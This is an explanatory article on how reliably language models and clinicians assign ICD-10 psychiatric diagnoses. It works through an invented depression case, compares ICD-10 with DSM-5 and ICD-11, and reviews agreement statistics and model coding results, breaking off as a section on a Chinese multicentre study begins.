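# Using language models for psychiatric diagnosis under ICD-10: reliability and validity

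## What does a psychiatric diagnosis under ICD-10 involve?

ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's (WHO's) catalogue of illnesses and their codes. Chapter V covers mental and behavioural disorders, whose codes all begin with F. To make a diagnosis, a psychiatrist gathers information about the patient's symptoms and history, compares it with WHO's description of each plausible disorder, and chooses the category or categories that fit. Most of these disorders have no blood test or brain scan that can confirm the diagnosis.

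Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take the same kind of account and return an ICD-10 diagnosis in seconds. Researchers have tested how often that diagnosis matches a psychiatrist's and whether the model gives the same one when asked again. What these tests measure depends largely on what a diagnostician has to do under ICD-10 and which part of that work the researchers gave the model.

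### The chapter and its rulebooks

WHO's manual for clinicians, *The ICD-10 Classification of Mental and Behavioural Disorders*, divides the chapter into ten blocks. It groups organic disorders and substance use disorders by cause, and the others mostly by a common theme or similar symptoms.

| Codes | Block | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| F00–F09 | Organic mental disorders | Dementia, delirium |
| F10–F19 | Disorders due to psychoactive substance use | Alcohol dependence, opioid withdrawal |
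| F20–F29 | Schizophrenia, schizotypal and delusional disorders | Schizophrenia, delusional disorder |
| F30–F39 | Mood disorders | Depressive episode, bipolar affective disorder |
| F40–F48 | Neurotic, stress-related and somatoform disorders | Panic disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder |
| F50–F59 | Behavioural syndromes with physiological disturbances | Anorexia nervosa, nonorganic insomnia |
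| F60–F69 | Disorders of adult personality and behaviour | Emotionally unstable personality disorder, pathological gambling |
| F70–F79 | Mental retardation (now intellectual disability) | Mild to profound grades |
| F80–F89 | Disorders of psychological development | Childhood autism, specific reading disorder |
| F90–F98 | Behavioural and emotional disorders of childhood onset | Hyperkinetic disorder, conduct disorder |

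The last code, F99, is for disorders that remain unspecified. Each character added to a code makes the diagnosis more specific. F32 is a depressive episode, F32.1 is a moderate one, and F32.11 is a moderate one with a cluster of mostly bodily signs that WHO calls the somatic syndrome. Anyone who scores a model therefore has to decide how many characters must match. If a model answers F32.1 and the psychiatrist wrote F32.2, only the first three characters match. Researchers also shorten the list of possible diagnoses. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) report that ICD-10 has more than 200 disorders and subcategories, but they gave the doctors in their survey a list of 30.

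WHO advises clinicians to record as many diagnoses as are needed to cover the clinical picture and to mark one as the main diagnosis, often the one that brought the patient into care. A model that has to return a single label therefore performs a narrower task than the clinician did.

The ICD-10 clinical manual, subtitled *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic guidelines*, allows for clinical judgement. Most entries describe the disorder in prose and then give the number and balance of symptoms usually needed for a confident diagnosis. If a patient meets only some of the requirements, the clinician may still record the diagnosis, marking it "provisional" if more information is likely to come or "tentative" if it is not. WHO gives symptom durations as general guidelines, and clinicians decide what to do when symptoms have lasted slightly longer or shorter than specified.

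In 1993, WHO published a second volume, *The ICD-10 Classification of Mental and Behavioural Disorders: Diagnostic criteria for research*, which replaces the prose with lettered and numbered conditions. WHO calls these conditions "purposefully restrictive". They let researchers assemble groups of patients who are similar in clearly stated ways, but the findings generalise less well. The volume omits the clinical descriptions, and WHO assumes that its users also have the clinical manual.

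The third text is the short glossary in ICD-10 itself. WHO considers it suitable for coders and clerical workers and does not recommend it to mental health professionals. If a prompt uses the glossary entry to describe a disorder, it gives the model less information than WHO thinks a clinician needs.

### One patient through the rules

Marta is an invented patient, a 34-year-old teacher. For five weeks she has felt low for most of the day, nearly every day, whatever happens around her. She no longer enjoys her choir and has stopped going. She wakes several times a night, has trouble concentrating when she marks homework, and has lost all confidence in her teaching. Her energy and appetite are normal. She still goes to work, but with considerable difficulty. She has never been through anything like this before, drinks little, and takes no drugs, and her doctor has found no physical illness.

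ICD-10 lists three typical symptoms of a depressive episode (F32): depressed mood, loss of interest and enjoyment, and reduced energy or easy fatigue. Marta has the first two, which is the minimum for a mild or moderate episode. WHO's clinical guidelines list seven further symptoms: poor concentration, low self-esteem and self-confidence, ideas of guilt and unworthiness, bleak views of the future, ideas or acts of self-harm or suicide, disturbed sleep, and diminished appetite. Marta has three of these. Her symptoms have lasted five weeks. The usual minimum is two, though in clinical use a shorter period may be enough if the symptoms are unusually severe and came on quickly.

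Severity depends partly on the count, and here the two volumes part ways.

| Grade | Clinical guidelines, minimum | Research criteria, minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (F32.0) | 2 typical + 2 further = 4 | 4 in total, 2 of them typical |
| Moderate (F32.1) | 2 typical + 3 further (preferably 4) = 5 | 6 in total, 2 of them typical |
| Severe (F32.2) | 3 typical + 4 further = 7, some of them intense | 8 in total, all 3 typical among them |

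With five symptoms, Marta can have a moderate episode under the clinical guidelines, and her trouble at work supports that rating, but under the research criteria her episode is mild. The lists of further symptoms also differ slightly. Pessimism is only in the clinical list, while the research list adds agitation or slowing and also counts increased appetite if the patient's weight has changed with it. If a paper reports severity "according to ICD-10" without naming the volume, readers can't tell whether Marta's episode should be rated mild or moderate.

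A clinician could disagree with the first verdict in any case. WHO calls the grading "a complicated clinical judgement" about the number, type and severity of symptoms, and says it offers three grades because many clinicians wanted them. In field trials of the 1987 draft, which had only mild and severe grades, many centres found comparatively low agreement on the mild grade.

WHO's research criteria also exclude an episode that stems from substance use or an organic mental disorder, and one in a person who has ever had a manic or hypomanic episode. An earlier depressive episode would change Marta's diagnosis to recurrent depressive disorder (F33) if at least two months ("several months" in the clinical guidelines) without significant mood symptoms separated the two episodes. None of this applies to her. The somatic syndrome requires about four of eight signs, including early waking and marked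 weight loss, and she has at most one. Her full code is F32.10 under the clinical guidelines and F32.00 under the research criteria.

Marta's diagnosis would change if she had spent nine days in a state of elation three years ago. Suppose she slept three hours a night without tiring, talked without pause, believed that she alone could reform the country's schools, and could not do her job at all. Under both volumes, this would count as a manic episode because it lasted at least a week, stopped her from working, and had enough of the characteristic signs. Her present state would be the same, but her diagnosis would be bipolar affective disorder, current episode mild or moderate depression (F31.3), rather than a depressive episode. A past hypomanic episode, which is milder, would normally change the diagnosis in the same way. The disagreement over whether her depression is mild or moderate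 would no longer affect the diagnosis, because F31.3 covers both.

Suppose instead that Marta has had no mania, but has heard two voices discussing her with each other most of the time for the past ten weeks. WHO lists such voices among a few symptoms, any one of which can be enough for a diagnosis of schizophrenia (F20) if it is very clear and has been present for most of a month or longer. The others include the belief that other people can hear one's thoughts, delusions that an outside force controls one's body, and persistent delusions that are completely impossible. Marta's voices began five weeks before her mood fell, so schizophrenia takes precedence over depression.

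If the voices and the low mood had begun together and been about equally prominent, the clinical guidelines would suggest schizoaffective disorder (F25). She would still not qualify under WHO's research criteria, because they require a mood episode of at least moderate severity and her five symptoms make only a mild one. ICD-10 counts voices that only accuse or insult the patient during a severe depression as part of the depression (F32.3).

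The ICD-10 hierarchy is a set of rules rather than a simple ranking. Overt brain disease or drug intoxication takes precedence over both schizophrenia and depression. A depressed person who has ever had a manic episode is diagnosed with bipolar disorder (F31) rather than a depressive episode (F32). The choice between schizophrenia (F20) and a mood disorder depends on the balance of the symptoms and the order in which they appeared. A short case description can easily omit the facts these rules require, and without them neither a psychiatrist nor a model can tell F32 from F31 or F20.

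### What changes under DSM-5 and ICD-11

Much of the research on language models uses either DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, or ICD-11, WHO's successor to ICD-10. A text revision of DSM-5, called DSM-5-TR, was published in 2022. The same patient can get a different diagnosis under each system, so a model's score under one may not hold under another.

Schizophrenia is the clearest example. ICD-10 requires one month of characteristic symptoms. WHO considered the six-month requirement in some national classifications but saw no advantage in it. Many patients with acute psychoses recover within two or three weeks, and amphetamine psychosis usually ends in about a month, so one month seemed long enough to distinguish those disorders from schizophrenia. In two large international studies, a substantial proportion of patients had typical symptoms for more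 than one month but less than six and then recovered well. DSM-5 requires six months of disturbance, including at least one month of active symptoms. A patient three months into a typical illness therefore has schizophrenia under ICD-10 but schizophreniform disorder under DSM-5. ICD-11 keeps the one-month requirement but requires at least two symptoms. Marta, whose only characteristic symptom is hearing voices, would not meet the criteria for schizophrenia in ICD-11 or DSM-5.

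ICD-10 places schizotypal disorder (F21), a lasting pattern of eccentric behaviour, odd beliefs and social withdrawal without outright psychosis, in its schizophrenia block. ICD-11 also groups it with schizophrenia. DSM-5 lists it in the schizophrenia chapter but gives its criteria among the personality disorders. If researchers group diagnoses into broad categories before scoring, the same answer can count as "schizophrenia spectrum" in one study and "personality disorder" in another. WHO does not recommend F21 for general use because its borders with simple schizophrenia and with the schizoid and paranoid personality disorders are unclear.

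ICD-10 divides personality disorders into eight named types in F60, including emotionally unstable personality disorder, which has an impulsive and a borderline form. DSM-5 has ten types, including a narcissistic type that has no code of its own in ICD-10. ICD-11 replaces the types with one diagnosis, which the clinician grades as mild, moderate or severe and may qualify with prominent traits or a borderline pattern. WHO had already conceded in the ICD-10 guidelines that it had not resolved how many criteria a patient must meet for these disorders, and that they might need a new kind of description.

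ICD-10 and DSM-5 differ less on depression, but the difference can still change the diagnosis in borderline cases. DSM-5 requires five of nine symptoms and does not count a loss of confidence unless it amounts to worthlessness or guilt. Marta, who has a depressive episode under ICD-10, has only four of the DSM-5 symptoms and so does not meet its criteria for a major depressive episode.

### Where ICD-10 is still in use

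ICD-10 remains the official classification in much of the world. For a 2025 survey, Boberg and colleagues recruited doctors in 19 countries that officially use it, four in South America and 15 in Europe, including France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. In the United States, psychiatrists usually diagnose using DSM-5-TR and record the diagnosis with codes from ICD-10-CM, the US modification of ICD-10.

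The move to ICD-11 is under way but uneven. In May, WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counted 132 countries "at various stages of implementation", which covers both countries with a plan and countries with a working system. Countries often adopt ICD-11 for death certificates before they adopt it in hospitals. According to the Australian Collaborating Centre's *Health Classifications Update #8* (2025), France expected to switch its mortality statistics in 2027 and its hospital admissions between 2028 and 2031, while the United Kingdom had only drafted a business case. From April to July 2026, the Pan American Health Organization and a Mexican partner trained professionals from 18 countries to code deaths in ICD-11 (PAHO, 2026). Psychiatrists will have to learn new rules as well as new codes, since ICD-11 has its own diagnostic manual. PAHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements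 for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* describes the manual as the work of hundreds of experts and thousands of clinicians.

### Coding, recognising, applying criteria

Papers on "automated ICD-10 diagnosis" cover three different jobs under one name.

Coding starts from a diagnosis that a clinician has already written down. For example, if the note reads "recurrent depression, currently moderate", a human or machine coder assigns F33.1. The clinician has done the clinical reasoning by then, so the coder mostly has to interpret synonyms, abbreviations, and misspellings, and follow the conventions of the code list.

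Recognition means naming a disorder from a description that leaves out the label, such as reading a paragraph about Marta and answering "depression". A reader can do this well by matching the pattern of symptoms to a disorder, without knowing how many symptoms ICD-10 requires.

In the worked example, the diagnostician applies the criteria by checking each condition, counting symptoms, comparing when they began, asking about past mania and drug use, and ruling out other diagnoses. With a real patient, the diagnostician must also find the facts by asking questions and judging the answers. WHO notes, for instance, that it often takes careful questioning to establish whether a person really experiences alien control of their thoughts or is joking or speaking metaphorically.

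Doing one of these tasks well is weak evidence that a system can do the next. A system can assign codes perfectly without being able to diagnose anyone. It can also name the right disorder for Marta but miscount her symptoms, an error that would affect the diagnosis only in a patient closer to a diagnostic boundary.

A language model receives each of these jobs as text. The prompt contains an instruction, the case, and perhaps the criteria or a list of permitted codes. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which developers adjusted by training the model on a vast body of writing, including psychiatric writing. The model can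 produce a diagnosis without consulting WHO's manual or counting symptoms against it. The manual's rules affect the answer if they are in the prompt or if the model can reproduce them from training, and the model counts symptoms if it writes out the count before answering. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce intermediate steps before answering, do this routinely. Because the program often picks partly at random among the likely tokens, the same case can yield different diagnoses on different runs. If the text omits a fact about the case, the model can't use that fact unless the set-up lets it ask for it.

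### How to read the scores

Suppose psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia in 20 of a study's 100 patients. A model gives the same diagnosis to 24 patients, including 16 of those 20.

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of cases with the diagnosis that the model also labels: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the diagnosis that the model also leaves without it: 72 of 80, or 90%.
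- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of the model's positive labels that match the psychiatrists': 16 of 24, or 67%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disorder is. If the same model, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, assessed 1,000 people of whom 20 have schizophrenia, it would identify 16 of them and wrongly label 98 others as having the disorder. Only 14% of its positive labels would be correct.

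Coding studies usually combine precision *P* and recall *R* into the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 1 when both are perfect. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) used 145,513 free-text descriptions of diagnoses that health professionals at a Madrid hospital group had written in Spanish. An expert panel had assigned 79,048 of them one or more of 85 standard codes. The researchers compared methods that count words with methods built on language models, and set aside 15% of the labelled entries for a final test. The best result, an F1 score of 0.866, came from e5_large, a 550-million-parameter model that turns text into numerical representations and that the team trained further on the hospital group's entries. It is a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of outputs, unlike a chatbot.

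That score pools all codes, so the common ones dominate it. Of the 85 codes, 29 made up 80% of all occurrences, and rare disorders remained hard to code. Another reason not to treat the score as a measure of diagnostic skill is that Ortega and colleagues replaced abbreviated ICD codes in the entries with the full names of the disorders before classification. This is sensible for a coding tool, since a human coder would read the codes too. In a test of diagnostic skill, it would count as leakage, meaning that the input gives away the answer.

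General-purpose chatbots did less well on whole clinical notes in 2024. On 50 psychiatric notes from the University of Illinois health system, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.73 for full ICD-10-CM codes, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.61) and Llama 3.2 (0.54). GPT-4o's score rose to 0.83 when only the first three characters had to match. Giving the models passages from the official coding guidelines barely changed the scores. GPT-4o often found the main code but missed the additional ones. It also coded conditions from the family history or from an initial diagnosis that the doctor had since dropped, and it coded generalised anxiety disorder where the note contained the word "anxiety" but the clinician had specified an adjustment disorder. These scores are not directly comparable with the Spanish figure because they weight every code equally and come from longer texts, and stronger models have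 long since replaced all three.

In coding, a disputed answer can usually be checked against the written diagnosis. In the other two jobs, scores depend on a reference diagnosis, which is itself a judgment that the study treats as correct. If two of three psychiatrists on a panel choose a depressive episode and the third chooses bipolar disorder, the study may adopt the majority view and count a model that agrees with the third psychiatrist as wrong.

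How far a reference diagnosis can be trusted depends first on its reliability, the degree to which repeated assessments of the same patient give the same result. If two psychiatrists agree on 70 of 100 patients, and chance would produce agreement on 40, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.50. The usual measures, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, both use this scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In a survey by Boberg and colleagues, doctors reached an alpha of 0.48 on written cases.

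Validity is the degree to which a diagnosis captures what it is meant to capture, and agreement cannot establish it. Suppose doctors follow 100 patients diagnosed with bipolar disorder and 100 diagnosed with depression for five years. If 60 of the first group and 10 of the second have a new manic episode, the choice of diagnosis helps predict mania. If 30 patients in each group have one, the diagnosis doesn't help predict mania, even if every psychiatrist and every model agreed on all 200 labels. How well ICD-10's categories do on tests of this kind is disputed.

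## How often do clinicians agree on an ICD-10 diagnosis?

Two doctors who diagnose the same written case under ICD-10 choose the same disorder a little more than half the time, according to the 2025 survey by Boberg and colleagues. This is a useful baseline for language models because in most tests they also read a text and name a disorder. Agreement among clinicians who assess real patients varies much more, from no better than chance to a kappa of almost 0.9. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers arranged the second opinion.

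### Nine cases, 1,038 doctors

The survey ran online for three months and drew 639 psychiatrists, 282 psychiatric residents and 117 other doctors working in adult psychiatry. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random, and most completed both, giving 1,902 diagnoses. The researchers wrote seven of the cases and adapted two from the *ICD-10 Casebook*. They agreed on a reference diagnosis for each new case, which senior psychiatrists then reviewed independently. The researchers describe these reference diagnoses as points of comparison, not as definitive truth.

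The researchers limited the doctors to 30 disorders and also merged related ones before scoring. Paranoid and hebephrenic schizophrenia counted as the same answer, as did a single depressive episode and recurrent depression. If one doctor had called Marta's depression mild and another had called it moderate, they would have counted as agreeing.

Overall, 66% of the diagnoses matched the reference, but the figure varied enormously from case to case.

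| Case | Reference diagnosis | Doctors who chose it | Common alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schizophrenia | 37% | Obsessive-compulsive disorder (41%) |
| 2 | Schizophrenia | 43% | Personality disorder (45%) |
| 3 | Schizophrenia | 54% | Bipolar disorder (25%) |
| 4 | Schizotypal disorder | 38% | Autism spectrum disorder (21%), schizophrenia (13%), depression (10%) |
| 5 | Bipolar disorder | 94% | |
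| 6 | Depression | 88% | |
| 7 | Anxiety disorder | 73% | Depression (17%) |
| 8 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 92% | |
| 9 | Personality disorder | 72% | Bipolar disorder (13%), cyclothymia (6%) |

Two doctors reading Case 5 would agree on the diagnosis almost nine times in ten, compared with about one time in three for Case 1. In Cases 1 and 2, the most common answer was not the reference diagnosis. The doctors recognised obsessive-compulsive disorder well in Case 8, but they missed the reference diagnosis when obsessions appeared alongside signs of psychosis.

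The overall result therefore depends on the mix of cases. On average, the doctors' diagnoses matched the reference about 84% of the time across the five cases outside the schizophrenia spectrum (schizophrenia and related disorders) and 43% across the four within it. Boberg and colleagues included three schizophrenia cases partly because earlier research had found the disorder hard to diagnose. The same doctors would probably have agreed more often if the study had included fewer schizophrenia cases.

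Seniority made little difference to agreement. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among both residents and other doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement also did not differ significantly between doctors with under five years of experience and those with fifteen or more.

### Correcting for chance

Across all nine cases, pairs of doctors gave the same diagnosis 54.9% of the time. To estimate how many of those matches were luck, the researchers took each diagnosis's share of all the answers, squared it, and added up the results. If a fifth of all answers were "schizophrenia", for example, two answers drawn at random would both be "schizophrenia" 4% of the time. The total over all diagnoses was 13.1%, which gives

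(0.549 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131) = 0.48.

The measure of agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle many raters who each judge only some of the cases. Cohen's kappa requires exactly two raters who have both judged every case.

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it falls when a disorder is rare, even if clinicians are just as good at recognising it. For example, two clinicians might each identify 90% of the patients with a disorder and correctly rule it out in 90% of the others, making mistakes independently of each other. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the disorder, the clinicians agree on 820 of the 1,000. Chance would produce agreement on 500, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

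Now suppose only 50 of the 1,000 patients have the disorder. The clinicians still agree on 820 patients, but each answers "no" for 860, so they would agree on about 76% by chance. Kappa drops to (0.82 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76) = 0.25. The drop partly reflects a real fall in agreement on positive diagnoses, since the second clinician confirms 410 of the first clinician's 500 positive diagnoses when the disorder is common but only 50 of 140 when it is rare.

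### Fifty years of field trials

Psychiatrists took diagnostic disagreement seriously well before ICD-10. In the early 1970s, the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974) then applied kappa to earlier studies and concluded that reliability was "not good". The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 with DSM-III, which gave each disorder explicit criteria, and ICD-10 later took the same approach.

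The table compares the kappas from that re-analysis with those from four later field trials, in which clinicians tried out a new or draft manual on patients. The ICD-10 and ICD-11 figures come from *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018), and the others come from Boberg and colleagues' comparison.

| | Before DSM-III | DSM-III | ICD-10 | DSM-5 | ICD-11 |
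|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.41, with depression | 0.83, with depression | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Depression | 0.41, with bipolar | 0.83, with bipolar | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Anxiety (generalised anxiety disorder in the last three trials) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| How the second clinician learned about the patient | Varied by study | Same or separate interview | Colleague's presentation | Separate interview | Same interview |

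The last row of the table explains the differences between these numbers better than a trend in which agreement rose, fell sharply with DSM-5 and recovered with ICD-11.

WHO tested the 1987 draft of ICD-10 in about 40 countries, according to the ICD-10 clinical manual. In those trials, one clinician interviewed the patient and presented the case to the others, who made their own diagnoses. Reed and colleagues note that this probably raised agreement, because the others all relied on the interviewer's account of what mattered.

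*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports a kappa of 0.28 for major depression. The criteria for the disorder had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain this figure. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The patient could tell them different things, and they could ask different questions. The trials also included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often left out.

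Overlapping disorders may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose one clinician diagnoses a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, an alcohol problem and generalised anxiety, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three diagnoses. In the Houston sample, most patients with any of these four disorders had more than one. This overlap may also explain why depression seems easy to diagnose in the survey of written cases, where 88% of doctors recognised it, but hard to diagnose in a clinic. Agreement also differed between hospitals. Kappa for bipolar I disorder, the form with full manic episodes, was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

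The ICD-11 trial removed most of these sources of disagreement because WHO wanted to test the guidelines themselves. Across 13 countries, 339 clinicians assessed 1,806 patients in pairs. One clinician interviewed the patient while the other watched and could add questions at the end, and then each made a diagnosis alone. The clinicians had only about two to four hours of training in the new guidelines. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. They were higher than the ICD-10 figures in 10 of 14 comparisons, but Reed and colleagues caution that the two trials differed too much for a statistical comparison.

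Even the DSM-III results, the high point in most accounts, are weaker evidence than they seem. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, put the DSM-III trial's overall kappa at 0.66 for patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately, while Boberg and colleagues cite 0.72. In a published reply, the DSM-5 team noted that the DSM-III clinicians had chosen which patients to assess and that nobody had checked whether they worked independently. Four of the trial's kappas were a perfect 1.00, but each was based on three patients or fewer.

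### How 0.5 became "good"

That exchange was about what level of agreement psychiatry should accept. In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss regarded only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory, and the DSM-III trial used the same threshold for "good agreement". In the DSM-5 trial, kappas of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 as "very good". Ten of the 15 adult diagnoses with precise enough estimates were good or better on that scale, but only major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, had a kappa above 0.7.

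Before the trial, the DSM-5 team had argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately checked patients for anaemia by looking at the inner eyelid, for instance, kappas ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, and for skin infections in children they were about 0.4. Spitzer and colleagues replied that the researchers who studied the skin infections had called their own result "poor".

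Both positions have some merit. Knowing that doctors in other fields also disagree is useful, but a more lenient label doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis depends on which psychiatrist was on duty. The survey's alpha of 0.48 is "good" on the DSM-5 scale, "moderate" on the scale that the ICD-11 researchers used, and "poor" under the conventions that Boberg and colleagues followed, which require at least 0.80 for acceptable agreement. Because the labels vary this much between scales, readers of a paper on language models should rely on the number instead.

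Agreement looks better when many studies are pooled. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) combined 93 studies of adults and found average kappas of 0.73 for both obsessive-compulsive disorder and eating disorders, 0.70 for psychotic disorders, 0.65 for both anxiety disorders and personality disorders, and 0.60 for PTSD. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. For psychotic disorders, the paper attributed 97% of the variation to real differences between studies, such as in patients or methods. The averages are therefore a poor guide to agreement in any one clinic.

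Even the ranking of disorders by agreement changes with the setting. PTSD had the lowest average in the meta-analysis but the second-highest kappa among adult diagnoses in the DSM-5 trial, at 0.67. Both hospitals that tested PTSD in the trial treated military veterans, and about half of their patients qualified for assessment as possible PTSD cases. Kappa tends to be higher when a disorder is common in the sample, as the worked example above shows.

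### Experts and the schizophrenia spectrum

The doctors in the ICD-10 survey were not specialists in schizophrenia, so their trouble with Cases 1 to 4 might have reflected a lack of expertise. Urkin, Parnas and colleagues (2024), in *Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, had already asked 30 leading international experts on these disorders for their best diagnosis of two written cases. Both cases were drawn from real patients with a disorder in the schizophrenia spectrum. In the first case, 22 of the experts chose a disorder in the spectrum, and in the second, 12 did. Only ten (33%) got both right. Researchers have since given the same two cases to language models.

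The experts' kappa was only 0.08, partly because of the study's design. When the answers are sorted into "in the spectrum" and "outside it", pairs of experts agreed about 55% of the time, but with only two possible answers, chance would produce 51%. If all 30 experts had placed both cases in the spectrum, chance agreement would have been 100% and kappa would have been impossible to calculate. Two-thirds of the experts missed at least one case, which is more informative than the kappa.

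*Schizophrenia spectrum disorders (SSD)* (2025) is a follow-up with ordinary psychiatrists and clinical psychologists. Of these clinicians, 50 of 70 placed the first case in the spectrum, but only 14 of 60 placed the second there, and 18% identified both. Their kappa was 0.29, higher than the experts', even though they were less accurate. Most of them agreed that the second case was outside the spectrum, which was wrong by the reference diagnosis.

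Urkin and colleagues suggest that decades of reliance on the manuals' simplified symptom lists may have eroded clinicians' ability to recognise typical illnesses. Their study could not test this because it had no earlier generation of psychiatrists for comparison. A second analysis of the 30 experts, *Clinical Activity and Psychopathological Knowledge Are Related to Real-World Performance* (2025), found that those with more clinical experience and less emphasis on research tended to do better, but the links were not statistically significant. The much larger ICD-10 survey found no clear effect of experience on agreement.

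### Why clinicians disagree

Clinicians sometimes disagree on a diagnosis because they have learned different things about the patient. *Does method matter?* (2023) compared a comprehensive assessment based on several interviews with a structured interview, in which the interviewer works through set questions, for 55 people on their first psychiatric admission. The DSM-IV diagnoses from the two methods agreed with a kappa of only 0.21. Even on the simpler question of whether the patient had a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder at all, kappa was 0.20. The structured interview took place 41 days after admission on average, so some patients may have changed in the meantime. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the wider literature on schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and also found only fair agreement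 between the two kinds of interview.

Written cases eliminate this problem because everyone reads the same words, but readers can still give different weight to each symptom. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors focused on the most striking feature of a case, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to less prominent signs of psychosis. Under the ICD-10 hierarchy, those signs should have decided the diagnosis. The errors support this explanation because they were not random. In Case 1, two diagnoses accounted for 78% of the answers, which looks more like a disagreement between two interpretations than a failure to understand the case.

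The ICD-10 rules also account for some of the disagreement. Answers varied most on Case 4, where the reference diagnosis was schizotypal disorder, a category whose boundaries WHO itself considers unclear. If the manual doesn't define where a disorder ends, careful readers will place the boundary differently, and more training would not make them agree unless it specified where the boundary is.

A clinician's low confidence in a diagnosis may be a useful warning that a colleague would disagree. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, a study from before DSM-III, pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases. This is almost the same raw agreement as in the 2025 survey. When both psychiatrists said they were certain, they agreed in 81% of cases.

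### What the survey measured

Boberg and colleagues did not tell the doctors in the ICD-10 survey to check each case against the diagnostic criteria. One could therefore reasonably argue that the 0.48 measures doctors' habits and not the classification. The researchers accept that their results may reflect routine judgement more than strict use of the criteria.

Clinicians do not always follow the written criteria when they make a diagnosis. *Kappa accuracy of prototypical diagnosis and ICD-10 criteria for mental disorders* (Rocha Neto, Cavalcanti and Telles Correia, 2022) describes psychiatric residents in Rio de Janeiro who receive regular training in ICD-10 but usually compare the patient with a mental picture of the typical case rather than check every criterion. In *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis* (2018), a survey of clinicians,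 more than half of the respondents reported having diagnosed schizophrenia in someone who did not meet the DSM criteria.

Clinicians would probably agree more often if they applied the diagnostic rules more strictly. When WHO tested the ICD-10 research criteria, agreement was higher than it had been for the clinical guidelines, though the clinicians in that trial also used a structured instrument to cover the criteria. No one has yet repeated the nine-case survey with doctors who must check each criterion. Until someone does, 0.48 is a fair baseline for clinicians reading cases unaided. It is a weaker baseline for a language model whose prompt contains the ICD-10 criteria, because the doctors did not have that help.

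Boberg and colleagues also argue that 0.48 may be close to an upper bound, and that agreement in ordinary practice is likely to be lower. The doctors in their study all had the same information, which the researchers selected as sufficient for a diagnosis. The short list of options and the merging of related disorders made agreement easier, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in diagnosis.

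This is persuasive as a comparison with two clinicians who see a patient separately and ask their own questions, but less so as a general limit. The researchers write that, apart from DSM-III, studies using live or videotaped interviews have not shown better agreement, but they leave out WHO's trials of ICD-10 and ICD-11, where kappas for schizophrenia were above 0.8. Clinicians in those trials also worked from shared information, and in the ICD-11 trial both saw the patient. The survey also included disproportionately many difficult cases, which lowers its average.

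Richer written material can also produce better agreement. In *Using data linkage to electronic patient records to assess the validity* (2018), two assessors reviewed the electronic records of 80 patients in England and sorted each patient's current and lifetime diagnoses into five broad ICD-10 groups. They agreed on 81%, with a kappa of 0.75. Their agreement with the diagnoses in the national hospital statistics was lower, at 69% for one assessor and 68% for the other, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.58. Among the larger groups, agreement was lowest for depression, where the first assessor agreed with 23 of the 44 hospital diagnoses.

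## How accurate are language models on real patient records?

In the largest test against ICD-10 diagnoses so far, GPT-4.0 gave the same diagnosis as the hospital for 71.7% of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in China. How impressive that is depends on who wrote the notes, which clues the researchers left in them, and which patients they excluded. In a smaller study that required models to pick one of 76 ICD-11 disorders, the best general-purpose model of late 2025 was right for about 60% of patients.

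### From admission note to discharge diagnosis

For *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected the records of patients treated at six public psychiatric centres between July 2017 and July 2024. Mood disorders, schizophrenia and related psychoses, and neurotic disorders made up 82% of the sample.

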